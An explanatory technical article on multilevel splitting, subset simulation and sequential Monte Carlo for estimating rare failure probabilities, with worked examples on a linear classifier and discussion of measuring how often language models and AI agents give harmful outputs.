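# Multilevel splitting and sequential Monte Carlo for estimating how often neural networks and AI agents fail

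## Why ordinary testing cannot measure rare failures

Multilevel splitting is a way of estimating very small probabilities by simulation. It is a Monte Carlo method, which means it draws random samples and averages over them, and it grew out of calculations in the 1940s of how much radiation gets through a shield. The method simulates many histories, copies the ones that come closer to the rare event, drops ones that don't, and corrects for the copying so that the final count still gives the right probability. Subset simulation, weighted ensemble and sequential Monte Carlo are closely related. Engineers have used these methods to study telecommunication networks and air traffic, and researchers have more recently applied them to neural networks and to AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text.

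Multilevel splitting and sequential Monte Carlo exist because simply running the system many times and counting the failures becomes impractical when failures are rare enough.

### What a failure probability is

A failure probability needs three ingredients: a system, an event that counts as failure, and a distribution from which the system's circumstances come. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write it for cars, aircraft and other machines under software control as

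P(fail) = E[ 1{ f(x) ∉ ψ } ]

Here x is a sequence of disturbances (a gust, sensor noise, a pedestrian stepping out), f turns them into a history of what happened, and ψ is the safety property that the history should satisfy. The indicator 1{·} equals 1 when the history violates the property and 0 otherwise, so its average over x is the chance of failure. The distribution of x is called the reference distribution, and it is the part people most often leave out. A claim that a model fails one time in ten thousand means little unless we know what distribution those ten thousand cases come from.

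Chance can enter an AI system's behavior in three places, one of which is the input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues studied how often a language model fails across the possible versions of school mathematics problems built from templates with variable details. A small subset of the versions accounted for most of the failures.

Another is the model itself. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and normally draws each token at random from a distribution it has computed, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak, meaning no special wording to get round the model's safety training. Each request was held fixed while the model gave one greedy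 answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and 10,000 random answers. An automatic judge scored the harm. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 random answers was harmful for 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate for greedy answers but reached 63.9% with random ones, a difference between the models that the greedy answers did not reveal.

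Finally, randomness can come from the environment. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Deterministic collision-avoidance software can still break that rule with some probability, because the wind and the other pilot's actions vary.

These choices give different numbers for the same system. Suppose that one user query in a thousand is dangerous, and that a model answers dangerous queries harmfully in 1% of its samples and never fails otherwise. The failure probability is 10⁻² for a dangerous query and 10⁻⁵ over all traffic. If the model uses greedy decoding, and this never picks the harmful answer, the probability is zero. If the model can search the web, and does harm only when the search also returns a particular kind of page, which happens one time in ten, the probability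 over all traffic is 10⁻⁶. All four figures are correct, but they describe different inputs or setups. The wording of the query also matters, since Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a request could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### What counting costs

Running the system N times on independent draws from the reference distribution, and dividing the number of failures by N, is called direct sampling (also crude or naive Monte Carlo). Its error is easy to derive. If the true failure probability is p, each run is a biased coin toss, and the number of failures has mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). Dividing by N gives an estimate whose mean is p, which is what one wants, and whose standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N). What matters for a small probability is the relative error, the standard deviation divided by the true value:

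relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

*Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) starts from this formula. For any fixed N, the relative error grows without limit as p shrinks. The product Np is the expected number of failures, so precision depends on how many failures turn up, and successful runs add almost nothing to it, however many there are.

A relative error of 10% requires Np = 100, or a hundred expected failures. If p is 10⁻⁶, that means N = 10⁸, a hundred million runs. At ten seconds a run, this takes more than thirty years of machine time, and spreading the runs over many machines doesn't reduce that total. An error of 10% is not especially precise, and cutting it to 1% would take a hundred times as many runs.

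A smaller test can make an accurate estimate impossible. With the same p = 10⁻⁶ and a budget of 100,000 runs, the tester sees no failures about 90% of the time and estimates zero. About 9% of the time, the tester sees exactly one failure and estimates 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too high. Any more failures make the estimate even higher. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues warn in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* that straightforward simulation can easily miss a small probability by orders of magnitude.

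### What a clean test establishes

If a test of N runs produces no failures, we can put an upper bound of 3/N on the failure probability p, at 95% confidence. The chance of N runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e⁻ᴺᵖ when p is small. This equals 5% when Np = ln 20, which is just under 3. If p were larger than 3/N, the test would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

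Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it when a side effect never appeared in a drug's trials, so the side effect's official frequency can be higher than its real one. This is expected because the rule gives only an upper bound. A thousand runs without a failure give a bound of 0.3% whether the system fails once in two thousand runs or once in a trillion.

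*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the separate question of how thorough the detection methods were behind a report of zero events. The same question applies to AI, where the detector is often another model. If that model misses half of all harmful answers, N clean runs bound only the rate of detected failures, and the bound on the real rate doubles from 3/N to 6/N.

With a perfect detector, showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ takes three million runs without a failure. That is still a lot, though far fewer than the hundred million needed to measure p, and a single failure would raise the upper bound.

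Whether one in a million is worth worrying about depends on how often people use the system. Angell and colleagues put the use of language models at billions of queries a day. At one billion queries, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ means a thousand failures daily. Even a modest product with a million queries a day would average one, and on any given day the chance of at least one is about 63%. Compare that with a safety test of a thousand clean runs. Its bound of 0.3% is compatible with three million failures in a billion queries. (All of this assumes that real traffic resembles the reference distribution, which is a large assumption.)

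In a way, safety training makes failures harder to measure. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models, and that later training and guardrails push them into the tail of the distribution, where they can be too rare for developers to observe in testing but still common enough to appear after release. Ordinary capability benchmarks also miss rare failures. Kim and colleagues compare 99.9% reliability with 99.999%, a hundredfold difference in failures. On a thousand-question test, the more reliable system would get a perfect score 99% of the time, but the less reliable one would still get a perfect score 37% of the time.

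### Two ways to reach the rare region

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the sample, then weights them to correct the estimate. Kahn (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, explains it with dice. The chance of throwing a total of three with two dice is 1/18. If the dice are loaded so that a one and a two each come up with probability 1/3 instead of 1/6, a total of three becomes four times as common. Counting each of those throws as a quarter keeps the estimate correct on average, with less than half the error for the same number of throws. In general, the method draws samples x from a proposal distribution q and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the reference distribution. The best q would produce only failures, in proportion to their probabilities under p, and the estimate would have no error. But Kahn noted that constructing this q takes at least as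 much computation as solving the original problem.

A poor q can do worse than direct sampling, as Glasserman and colleagues warn, and a good one gets harder to find as the number of random choices grows. The weight of a 200-token answer is a product of 200 ratios, one per token. If, as a rough model, the ratios are independent, each with mean 1 and a variance of only 0.05, the mean square of the product is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few samples then carry nearly all the weight, and the effective sample size is roughly the number of samples divided by 17,000. This is why Angell and colleagues, who sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, keep that version close to the original.

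Markov chain Monte Carlo reaches the rare region by walking. It begins with one sample, proposes a random change to it, and either accepts the change or stays put, over and over. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the chance of accepting a move from x to y is

min( 1, π(y) g(x | y) / (π(x) g(y | x)) )

where π is the distribution one wants to sample from and g(y | x) is the probability of proposing y from x. In the long run, under mild conditions, the walk visits each state in proportion to π. For text, Dorman and colleagues cut a completion at some point, generate a new ending, and accept or reject the result. To sample only failures, one lets π be the reference distribution restricted to failures, which amounts to rejecting every proposal that doesn't fail.

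Neighbouring samples in such a walk resemble each other, so a thousand steps give less information than a thousand independent draws, and a walk among failures needs a failure to start from. A more basic limitation is that the acceptance rule uses only the ratio π(y)/π(x), so the normalising constant of π cancels. This lets the walk run when the constant is unknown, but for the reference distribution restricted to failures, the constant is the failure probability. The walk can therefore produce many examples of failure but cannot, on its own, estimate how common failures are.

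### Finding a failure is a different task

In much AI safety testing, a person or an optimiser keeps altering a prompt, image or traffic scene until the system fails. Corso and colleagues call this falsification and treat it as a separate task from estimating the failure probability. Falsification is often more useful, since developers can fix the failures it finds. But it selects inputs because they cause failures, regardless of how often those inputs occur. It may find a gibberish string that bypasses a model's safeguards but that no user will ever type, and miss a failure that occurs on one ordinary query in ten thousand.

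Finding the most likely failure, which Corso and colleagues count as a separate task, is not enough to estimate how often a system fails. If one system has a single failing input with probability 10⁻⁹, and another has a million failing inputs with probability 10⁻¹⁰ each, the second looks ten times safer when judged by its most likely failure. But it fails with probability 10⁻⁴, a hundred thousand times as often as the first.

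An unsuccessful search for failures is also hard to interpret. The 3/N bound assumes independent draws from the reference distribution. An optimiser's attempts don't meet that assumption, so ten thousand failed attacks don't show that the failure probability is below 3 in 10,000. A proof that no failure exists would remove the uncertainty, but such proofs are hard to obtain for large systems.

### Where splitting came from

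Researchers calculating radiation shields were the first to need a way around this problem. A neutron entering a slab collides with atoms until it is absorbed, bounces back, or gets through. Almost none get through a thick shield, so a faithful simulation spends nearly all its computation on neutrons that are absorbed or bounce back. *Particle histories for plane slabs* (Kahn, 1948) already weighed simulating many simple histories against simulating fewer, more elaborate ones. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic $\beta$-plane turbulence* (2020) traces splitting to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project, and Kahn's 1957 account credits the idea and its name to von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam.

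Later papers cite Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris's description of splitting in *Monte Carlo method* (1951), which Householder, Forsythe and Germond edited from a symposium held in Los Angeles in the summer of 1949. As Glasserman and colleagues quote the rule, a particle that moves from a less important region into a more important one splits into two, each with half the weight, and the two are then treated independently.

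Suppose a shield has twenty layers, each of which stops half the particles that reach it, so about one particle in a million gets through. A direct simulation that starts with a thousand particles would most likely have none left to enter the last layer. If the simulation instead replaces each survivor with two copies, each with half its weight, at every boundary between layers, about a thousand particles enter the last layer. About five hundred get through, each with a weight of 2⁻¹⁹. Dividing their total weight by the original thousand gives about 2⁻²⁰, which is the correct probability.

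In splitting, the particles obey the same physics throughout, and the person running the calculation only decides which ones to copy. Kahn saw this as the advantage over importance sampling when the distribution exists only as a complicated procedure for generating samples. In such cases, one may have a good idea of which regions matter but no way to steer samples into them. One can still see where a sample goes and then decide what to do with it. Outside nuclear physics, the idea was largely forgotten until the 1990s, when it became popular in chemistry, molecular dynamics and the study of communication networks.

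## How multilevel splitting works, step by step

Some systems have natural levels, such as the layers of a radiation shield, which a neutron must cross in order. For most systems, the tester has to define the levels using a score function S, a number that should rise as failure gets closer. For an image classifier, the score might measure how close an image is to being mislabeled, and for a simulated aircraft, how close it comes to another aircraft. The tester picks a threshold L that every failure reaches, then estimates P(S(X) ≥ L), where X is an input or trajectory from the reference distribution. Some harmless cases may also reach L. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Gozzo, 2025), which applies the method to pricing financial options, corrects for these by multiplying the estimate by the fraction of the final population that actually fails.

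### Turning one small probability into several larger ones

Take a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₘ = L. Anything that scores at least L₂ also scores at least L₁, so the events are nested. This means that the conditional probability P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) is just P(S ≥ L₂) divided by P(S ≥ L₁). Multiplying all such ratios together gives

P(S ≥ L) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ Lₘ | S ≥ Lₘ₋₁)

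because each numerator except the last cancels the denominator that follows it. The identity is exact for any choice of levels and doesn't require the stages to be independent.

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, illustrates the product of conditional probabilities with a coin that has to land heads m times in a row. If the k-th event is "the first k flips are all heads", every conditional probability is 1/2 and the product is 1/2ᵐ, or about one in a million for m = 20.

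Instead of the hundred million direct samples needed to estimate 10⁻⁶ to within 10%, a probability of 0.1 takes only 900. Six factors of 0.1 multiply to 10⁻⁶. (The errors of the six factors add up, so the total is not quite as cheap as six times 900.)

Estimating the second factor requires samples from the reference distribution restricted to scores above L₁, estimating the third requires samples from above L₂, and so on. Splitting builds each restricted sample from the previous stage's samples that scored above the threshold. Drawing samples from the full distribution and discarding those below the threshold would take as much computation as direct sampling.

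### One round, on a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of an image's pixels and picks the label based on whether the sum is above or below zero. Suppose it labels an image correctly, and we add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. The noise shifts the weighted sum by a Gaussian amount. We define the score as the shift toward the wrong label, measured in standard deviations, so the score is a standard normal variable however many pixels the image has. If the label changes when the score passes 4.753, the failure probability under the normal distribution is 10⁻⁶, and we can check the method's estimate against this known value.

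Each particle is a complete noise pattern, with one value per pixel. Starting with 1,000 patterns from the reference distribution, one round goes like this:

1. Compute the score of every particle.
2. Set the next level.
3. Discard the particles below the level, and multiply the running estimate by the fraction that remain.
4. Copy randomly chosen survivors until there are 1,000 particles again.
5. Give the copies fresh randomness in a way that keeps them above the level.

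With a conditional probability of 0.1 at each stage, the levels are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. The table shows one run with made-up survivor counts, which vary around 100 about as much as real ones would.

| Stage | Population at the start | Its median score | Next level | Survivors out of 1,000 | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all noise patterns | 0.00 | 1.28 | 109 | 0.109 |
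| 2 | scores above 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.33 | 93 | 0.0101 |
| 3 | scores above 2.33 | 2.58 | 3.09 | 88 | 8.92 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | scores above 3.09 | 3.29 | 3.72 | 112 | 9.99 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | scores above 3.72 | 3.89 | 4.26 | 91 | 9.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | scores above 4.26 | 4.42 | 4.75 | 89 | 8.09 × 10⁻⁷ |

The final estimate is 19% too low, a typical error for a population of this size. The run ends with 89 failures to examine, whereas 6,000 direct samples would produce 0.006 failures on average.

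The fifth step is essential because it adds fresh randomness, and copying a particle never creates a new score. The highest score among 1,000 standard normal draws is usually around 3.2, so without that randomness a run would typically fill up with duplicates of its best few particles and stall before reaching 3.72. There are two ways to supply the randomness, and which is available depends on the system.

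### Refilling with Markov chain moves

A noise pattern has no beginning or end, so it has no midpoint to restart from. *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* (Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, 2011) addresses the same difficulty in estimating how often a copy-protection device mistakes an ordinary file for one with a hidden digital watermark. In 1997 a standards group asked for at most one false alarm in 400 hours, with one decision every ten seconds, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per decision. Manufacturers later claimed a rate of 10⁻¹². The device's detector was a black box that returned a score for any file.

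For inputs like these, the algorithm changes each copy a little at random and checks that it is still above the level. This is rejuvenation. When the reference distribution is Gaussian, one of the moves that Guyader and colleagues give is

x′ = (x + σW) / √(1 + σ²)

where x is the current pattern, W is a fresh Gaussian pattern and σ sets the size of the step. Adding σW raises the variance of each value from 1 to 1 + σ², and the division brings it back to 1, so patterns that follow the reference distribution still follow it after the move. If x′ scores above the current level, it replaces x. If not, x stays where it is.

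If the population starts with the correct distribution within the region above the level, this rule preserves it. In the full space, moves from any pattern a to any pattern b are as common as moves from b to a. Rejecting moves that leave the region removes the moves across its border in both directions and leaves the moves inside it balanced.

For the linear classifier, the formula above applies directly to the score, so the acceptance rates are easy to calculate. With σ = 0.5, a move from a score of 2.40, just above the level of 2.33, has a 34% chance of success. From 4.30, just above the level of 4.26, the chance is only 17%. When a move fails, the copy remains identical to its parent, and even after a successful move the two are similar. Guyader and colleagues therefore apply the move repeatedly until the copy is nearly independent of its starting point. They analyse an idealised algorithm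 in which it is fully independent, and acknowledge that practical versions don't quite achieve this.

### Refilling by branching

When a process unfolds in time, the algorithm can also replace discarded particles by branching. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, call this case the dynamic setting, as opposed to the static setting of fixed inputs. Each particle is a whole trajectory, and its score is the highest value the score function reached along the way. To replace a discarded trajectory, the algorithm picks a survivor, copies its path up to the moment it first reached the level, and simulates the rest again with new random numbers.

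There is no accept-or-reject step, because the copied part of the path has already reached the level. The new ending may reach a higher score or fall straight back. Either way, it is a fair draw of what happens next, provided the process is Markov, meaning that its present state contains everything about the past that can affect the future.

The saved state has to be complete. Suppose a simulated car's controller averages its last ten sensor readings, but the saved state holds only the car's position and speed. The restarted runs then behave as if the car had just been switched on, so the estimate is for a slightly different system. Branching also needs some randomness after the restart, because otherwise each new run will repeat its parent's ending exactly.

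Simulated time usually advances in steps, so a trajectory goes from below the level at one step to above it at the next, and rarely lands exactly on it. Bréhier and colleagues point out that one must then choose whether to cut the copy just before or just after the crossing. Gozzo cuts it at the first step at or above the level, which guarantees that the copy counts as having passed the level.

Markov chain moves can also refill the population when the simulation runs in time. Such a simulation is a function of all the random numbers it uses, so one can treat the list of those numbers as an input set before the run and rejuvenate it with Markov chain moves. Engineers do this when simulating buildings in earthquakes, and Zuev mentions that the list can easily run to a thousand numbers there. This approach works even when the simulator cannot save its state. But changing an early random number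 requires resimulating everything after it, while branching simulates only what comes after the crossing.

### Fixed levels

The oldest form of the method works like the shield example, except that the tester chooses the levels beforehand and each trajectory that reaches one splits into R copies instead of two. The estimate is the number of failures at the end, divided by the product of the number of starting trajectories and all the splitting factors. For a process with the same conditional probabilities as the linear classifier, starting 1,000 trajectories and splitting tenfold at each of the first five levels would yield about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100/(1,000 × 10⁵) = 10⁻⁶.

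The splitting factor has to match how hard each level is to reach. With 20 copies instead of ten, the population doubles at every level, and about 32,000 trajectories enter the last stage. With five copies, it halves each time, and only about 31 enter the last stage, where three of them fail. Glasserman and colleagues proved that, as the event becomes rarer, the best factor keeps the expected number of trajectories reaching each level roughly constant.

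Another version avoids the problem by fixing the population size. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, describe it for fixed inputs:

1. Find the fraction of the N particles that have reached the next level.
2. Draw N new particles at random, with replacement, from those that have.
3. Move each of the new particles independently, rejecting any move that falls below the level.
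4. Go on to the next level, and stop after the last.

The estimate is the product of the fractions, as in the table above. If no particle reaches a given level, the run stops and the estimate is zero.

Both versions need well-placed levels. For a given number of levels, the best placement makes all the conditional probabilities equal, but finding it requires knowing the probability of exceeding each level, which is roughly what the simulation is meant to estimate. A tester who doesn't know how the score is distributed might space the levels evenly instead. For the linear classifier, six evenly spaced levels let 21% of the particles through at the first stage but under 3% at the last, so the early stages waste effort and the final one depends on about 27 survivors.

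### Adaptive levels

The way out is to let the particles set the levels. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, proposed this for trajectories that start near a safe state and almost always return to it. Their algorithm simulates n trajectories and keeps k of them at each step:

1. Run all n trajectories until they return to the safe state, and record the highest score of each.
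2. Sort the scores. The next level is the highest score among the n − k worst trajectories.
3. Keep the k best trajectories as they are, and replace the others with new ones that start from the new level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches the failure threshold.
5. Estimate the failure probability as r × (k/n)ᴶ, where J is the number of levels set before the threshold and r is the fraction of the final trajectories that fail.

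In their setting the state is a single number, so every trajectory that crosses a level crosses it at the same point, and it doesn't matter which of them a new trajectory branches from. With more dimensions, trajectories cross at different points, so each new one has to branch from a randomly chosen survivor. Gozzo warns that using a fixed rule to choose which trajectories to remove or copy biases the estimate.

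The 2007 paper tested the algorithm on a randomly jittering point that drifts steadily toward zero. The probability that the point, starting from 1, reaches 12 before 0 is known to be 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 20,000 trajectories, the estimate came within about 5% of that value. Direct sampling would need about four billion trajectories to produce one success on average.

For the linear classifier, the adaptive version with 1,000 particles keeps the top 100 at each level, so the fraction kept is fixed and the levels vary from run to run. A typical run might set them at 1.25, 2.34, 3.13, 3.74 and 4.31. If 118 of the 1,000 particles above 4.31 then score over the failure threshold of 4.753, the estimate is 0.118 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.18 × 10⁻⁶. Another run might find only 95 failures in its sixth population. Since that is less than a tenth, it sets a sixth level just below 4.753 and refills once more, and nearly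 all of the new particles fail. The number of levels can therefore differ between runs on the same problem, and r, the fraction of the last population that fails, compensates for this in the estimate.

Using the particles to set the levels adds little overhead. The algorithm has to sort them and can't run them entirely separately. A thesis by M. J. J. Garvels (2000) suggested spending about 10% of the effort on a trial run to place the levels, then running ordinary splitting with those levels. The adaptive algorithm does both in a single run. Cérou and Guyader's 2014 paper proved that, with large populations, the version with Markov chain moves is as precise as splitting with optimally placed fixed levels.

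Bréhier and colleagues show that handling tied scores carelessly can bias the results, and ties are common when time moves in discrete steps. Suppose the score is a grade from 1 to 10 and the algorithm is meant to remove the 100 lowest of 1,000 particles, but 300 of them share the lowest grade. If it removes all 300, it has to multiply the estimate by 0.7 instead of the planned 0.9. If all the particles have the same score, none is left to copy and the run has to stop.

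### Replacing one particle at a time

Guyader and colleagues took the adaptive idea to its limit and removed only the single worst particle at each step:

1. Find the lowest score among the N particles. This is the new level.
2. Remove the particle that has it.
3. Copy one of the other particles at random, and apply Markov chain moves to the copy, rejecting any that fall below the level.
4. Repeat until the lowest score is above the failure threshold.

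If this took M replacements, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)ᴹ, because each replacement cuts off about 1/N of the remaining probability.

Reaching the threshold takes about N ln(1/p) replacements. To see why, we can measure a particle's progress by −ln P(S ≥ s), where s is its score. Progress is zero at the bottom of the score's range and ln(1/p) at the threshold, which is 13.8 for the linear classifier, where p = 10⁻⁶. For particles from the reference distribution, progress follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the score function, as long as the score varies continuously. The lowest of N such values is 1/N on average. The exponential distribution has no memory, so once all the particles are above some level, their progress beyond that level follows the same distribution. Each replacement therefore advances the level by 1/N on average.

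With 1,000 particles, the linear classifier example takes about 13,800 replacements. A run that needed 13,700 would give an estimate of 0.999¹³⁷⁰⁰, or 1.11 × 10⁻⁶. If every replacement uses 20 Markov chain moves to separate the copy from its parent, the run evaluates the classifier roughly 276,000 times. The replacements also have to happen one after another, so extra processors help little. Removing more particles at once reduces the number of sequential steps.

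Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, treats all these choices as one algorithm, which removes the k lowest of n particles at each step and multiplies its probability estimate by 1 − k/n. Here k is the number of particles removed, whereas Cérou and Guyader used k for the number kept. Setting k = 1 gives the last-particle method, and setting n = 1,000 and k = 900 gives the version that keeps a tenth of the particles.

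### Subset simulation

Engineers developed the same method independently. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) and tested it on a vibrating oscillator and a five-storey building in an earthquake. Guyader and colleagues knew of no earlier use of splitting for fixed inputs, but they say that Au and Beck did not connect their method to splitting and that rare-event researchers overlooked the paper. The direction of the score can also differ between the two literatures. In much of the engineering work, failure means that a performance function drops to zero or below, so the thresholds decrease instead of increasing.

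Zuev sets out the algorithm as follows, with n samples per level and a level probability q, usually 0.1:

1. Draw n samples from the reference distribution and sort them by score.
2. If at least qn of them are failures, stop.
3. Otherwise, put the next level halfway between the scores of the last sample in the top qn and the first one below it.
4. Use each of the top qn samples as the seed of a Markov chain that stays above the level, and run it until the chain has 1/q members, including the seed.
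5. Pool the chains into a new population of n, sort it, and go back to step 2.

The estimate is qᴶ times the fraction of failures in the last population, where J is again the number of levels.

Subset simulation differs from the other adaptive versions in how it uses its Markov chains. It keeps every step, whereas Guyader and colleagues take many steps and keep only the last, so that the copy is nearly independent of its parent. The seeds already follow the right distribution, so the chains don't need a warm-up period, and each new member requires one evaluation of the system. But the ten members of a chain resemble one another and carry less information than ten independent samples. The original method also uses a modified Metropolis algorithm that proposes a change to each input variable separately, because the standard form works poorly with many variables.

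Zuev's example is close to the linear classifier. The system fails when the sum of two standard normal inputs exceeds 9, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. With 1,000 samples per level and q = 0.1, the run set nine levels and used 9,100 samples, 1,000 at the start and 900 new ones at each of the nine levels. Its estimate was 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 58% too high, but 9,100 direct samples would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

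Opinions differ on what fraction of the particles to keep at each level. Au and Beck found that 0.1 worked well, and Zuev reports that later analyses supported this. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives a range from 0.1 to 0.3. Cérou and Guyader suggest keeping three quarters. For a probability of 10⁻⁶, this requires 48 levels, compared with six when keeping 0.1, but each level replaces only a quarter of the particles instead of nine tenths.

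### All of them as sequential Monte Carlo

A sequential Monte Carlo algorithm draws a population of particles from a distribution π₀ that is easy to sample, then adapts the population to each of the distributions π₁, …, πₘ in turn. At step k, it weights each particle x in proportion to πₖ(x)/πₖ₋₁(x), resamples the population so that particles with large weights get more copies, and then moves the particles at random in a way that leaves πₖ unchanged.

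To get multilevel splitting, let πₖ be the reference distribution restricted to scores of at least Lₖ:

πₖ(x) = π₀(x) · 1{S(x) ≥ Lₖ} / Zₖ, where Zₖ = P(S(X) ≥ Lₖ)

Within the population from πₖ₋₁, the weight is then the same for every particle that has reached Lₖ and zero for the rest. Resampling by these weights discards the particles below the level and copies those above, and the random move is the rejuvenation step. If we take the weight as 1 or 0, its average over πₖ₋₁ is Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁, the conditional probability in the factorisation. Since Z₀ = 1, the product of these averages is Zₘ, the failure probability. An ordinary Markov chain among the failures can't provide this normalising constant, but sequential Monte Carlo obtains it by comparing each distribution with the one before.

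The variants carry out these steps differently. The fixed-population version sets its sequence of distributions in advance, while the adaptive version chooses each distribution based on the current particles. The last-particle version takes thousands of tiny steps and resamples one particle at each. Subset simulation builds its next population from every state in its Markov chains. The older scheme, which makes R copies of a particle each time it crosses a level, follows the same sequence of distributions but lets the population size vary instead of resampling back to N.

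The same framework covers trajectories if the level plays the role of time. Each particle is a path up to its first crossing of the current level, and the random move continues the path until it reaches the next level or returns to the safe state. Bréhier and colleagues use this view to prove that their adaptive estimates are correct on average for any score function and any number of particles.

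This connection is useful because mathematicians had already studied sequential Monte Carlo closely, partly for tracking problems, where it is called particle filtering. Cérou, Del Moral and colleagues (2012) used that theory in *Sequential Monte Carlo for rare event estimation* to calculate the variance of ordinary multilevel splitting. They found where it could be reduced and arrived at adaptive levels for fixed inputs. The general framework also allows weights other than 0 and 1. For instance, one could weight particles by e^(βS) and raise β gradually, making low scores less likely without a sharp cut-off. Johansen, Del Moral and Doucet, in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for Rare Events*, developed algorithms in this general family for fixed tail probabilities and rare trajectories.

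The last population is also a sample of failures, roughly in proportion to how often they would really occur, so averages over it describe a typical failure. For the linear classifier, the average score among failures is 4.95, only about 0.2 above the threshold, so most of the noise patterns that cause failures barely exceed it.

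## How accurate the estimate is

A splitting estimate is a product of measured fractions, each with its own sampling error. These errors are easiest to calculate in an ideal case, where the N particles at every stage are independent draws from the reference distribution above the current level. Real particles are copied from one another and never quite meet this condition, so the ideal formulas give the best achievable accuracy.

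### Fixed levels

At each level, the fraction of particles that pass is a direct-sampling estimate of the conditional probability pₖ. Its relative variance (the square of the relative error) is therefore (1 − pₖ)/(N pₖ). The mean square of a product of independent quantities is the product of their mean squares, which gives

1 + relative variance = ∏ [ 1 + (1 − pₖ)/(N pₖ) ]

With thousands of particles the cross terms are tiny, and the relative variance is close to the plain sum

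Σ (1 − pₖ)/(N pₖ)

For the linear classifier, with six levels that each have a conditional probability of 0.1, each term is 9/N and the total is 54/N. With 1,000 particles, the relative error is the square root of 0.054, or about 23%.

The sum of the terms is smallest when all the pₖ are equal, because their product is fixed at p. With m equal levels, the relative variance is m(p^(−1/m) − 1)/N. For p = 10⁻⁶, this is 54/N with six levels, 25.9/N with twelve and 16.0/N with 48. As m grows, the relative variance approaches ln(1/p)/N, which is 13.8/N for this p. No set of levels can go below this limit, since eʸ − 1 is never less than y. Bréhier uses the limit as the benchmark for adaptive versions.

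More levels also mean more work if the algorithm refreshes the whole population at each one. Lagnoux, in *Rare Event Simulation*, minimised the variance for a fixed number of simulated stages and found that the best conditional probability is about 0.2, however small p is. For p = 10⁻⁶, a 10% error then requires nine stages and about 29,500 draws. Six stages at 0.1 require 32,400, so tuning the conditional probability saves little work.

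### The last-particle version

Replacing only the worst particle each time avoids that extra work. The previous section measured progress by −ln P(S ≥ s) and showed that each replacement increases it by 1/N on average. These increases are independent and exponentially distributed, so the levels, measured on this scale, form a Poisson process, a pattern of random points with a constant average rate, here N per unit of progress. *Moving Particles* (2014) derives this from single particles. If we keep redrawing one particle above its own latest score, its successive scores form a Poisson process with rate 1 on the same scale, so N independent particles together have rate N.

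The number of replacements M needed to cover a distance of ln(1/p) therefore follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). The estimate is (1 − 1/N)ᴹ. For a Poisson variable with mean λ, the average of zᴹ is e^(λ(z − 1)). Setting z = 1 − 1/N gives exactly p, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Setting z = (1 − 1/N)² gives its mean square, and from that

relative variance = p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ ln(1/p)/N

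This is the limit that fixed levels only approach.

Removing a few particles per step instead of one barely reduces accuracy. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela proved in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* that the limiting variance is the same for any fixed number k of particles removed per step. *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* (2026) uses k = 1 on the grounds that it minimises the asymptotic variance. That is a reason to avoid removing a large fraction of the population, but with thousands of particles, k = 10 would be nearly as accurate.

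### What a 10% error costs

The table compares the number of system runs needed to estimate p = 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10%. The figures in the third column hold if each new particle is an independent draw and takes one run. Those in the last column hold if each refreshed particle takes 100 Markov chain steps, with one run per step.

| Method | Particles | Runs, ideal case | Runs with 100 steps per refreshed particle |
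|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | – | 100 million | 100 million |
| Six levels at 0.1 | 5,400 | 32,400 | 2.7 million |
| Last-particle version | about 1,400 | about 20,000 | 1.9 million |

The last-particle version makes about 19,000 replacements. In the ideal case, it needs about 5,000 times less computation than direct sampling, but the Markov chain steps reduce this factor to about 50. With six levels, they reduce the factor from about 3,000 to 37.

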